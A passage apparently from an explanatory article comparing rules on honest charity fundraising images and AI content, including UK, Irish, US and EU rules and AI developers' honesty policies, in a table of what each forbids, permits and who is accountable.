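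Donors have no regular way to enforce either company's rules. They can complain to a charity and then to the regulator, but the companies' rules don't entitle them to an investigation or a refund. The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | What it forbids | What disclosure permits | Who answers for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dóchas code (2007) | Untruthful or stereotyped images, and images used without the subject's permission, where avoiding them is practical | Nothing specific | The charity, with a complaint to Dóchas as the next step |
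| Bond's guidelines (2019) | Staging or editing that misrepresents people, and all composite stories | Models, actors and openly fictional images | The charity |
| UK fundraising code (2025) | Misleading donors by omission, inaccuracy or exaggeration | Altered case studies that represent real situations | The charity and its trustees, or an outside fundraiser |
| UK guidance on AI (2025) | Using AI in ways that break the code | AI content that a person has checked, with more disclosure where the risk of misleading is higher | The charity, even if a supplier runs the tool |
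| US fraud law, after *Telemarketing Associates* | Knowingly false statements that matter to donors and succeed in misleading them | Keeping a large fee, which fundraisers need not volunteer | The fundraiser, in court |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulative or deceptive AI that is likely to cause significant harm | No exception for labelled content that still meets the conditions | Whoever supplies or uses the system |
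| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Undisclosed deep fakes and some undisclosed AI text | Labelled deep fakes | The organisation using the AI for labels, and the developer for machine-readable marks |
| Anthropic's constitution (2026) | Lying to or deceiving anyone Claude interacts with, including by white lies | Fiction, role-play and one-sided arguments that the context makes clear | Anthropic, through training, with no complaints procedure for donors |
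| OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) | Misleading the user, including by white lies | Personas and games that the user understands | OpenAI, through training, with no complaints procedure for donors |
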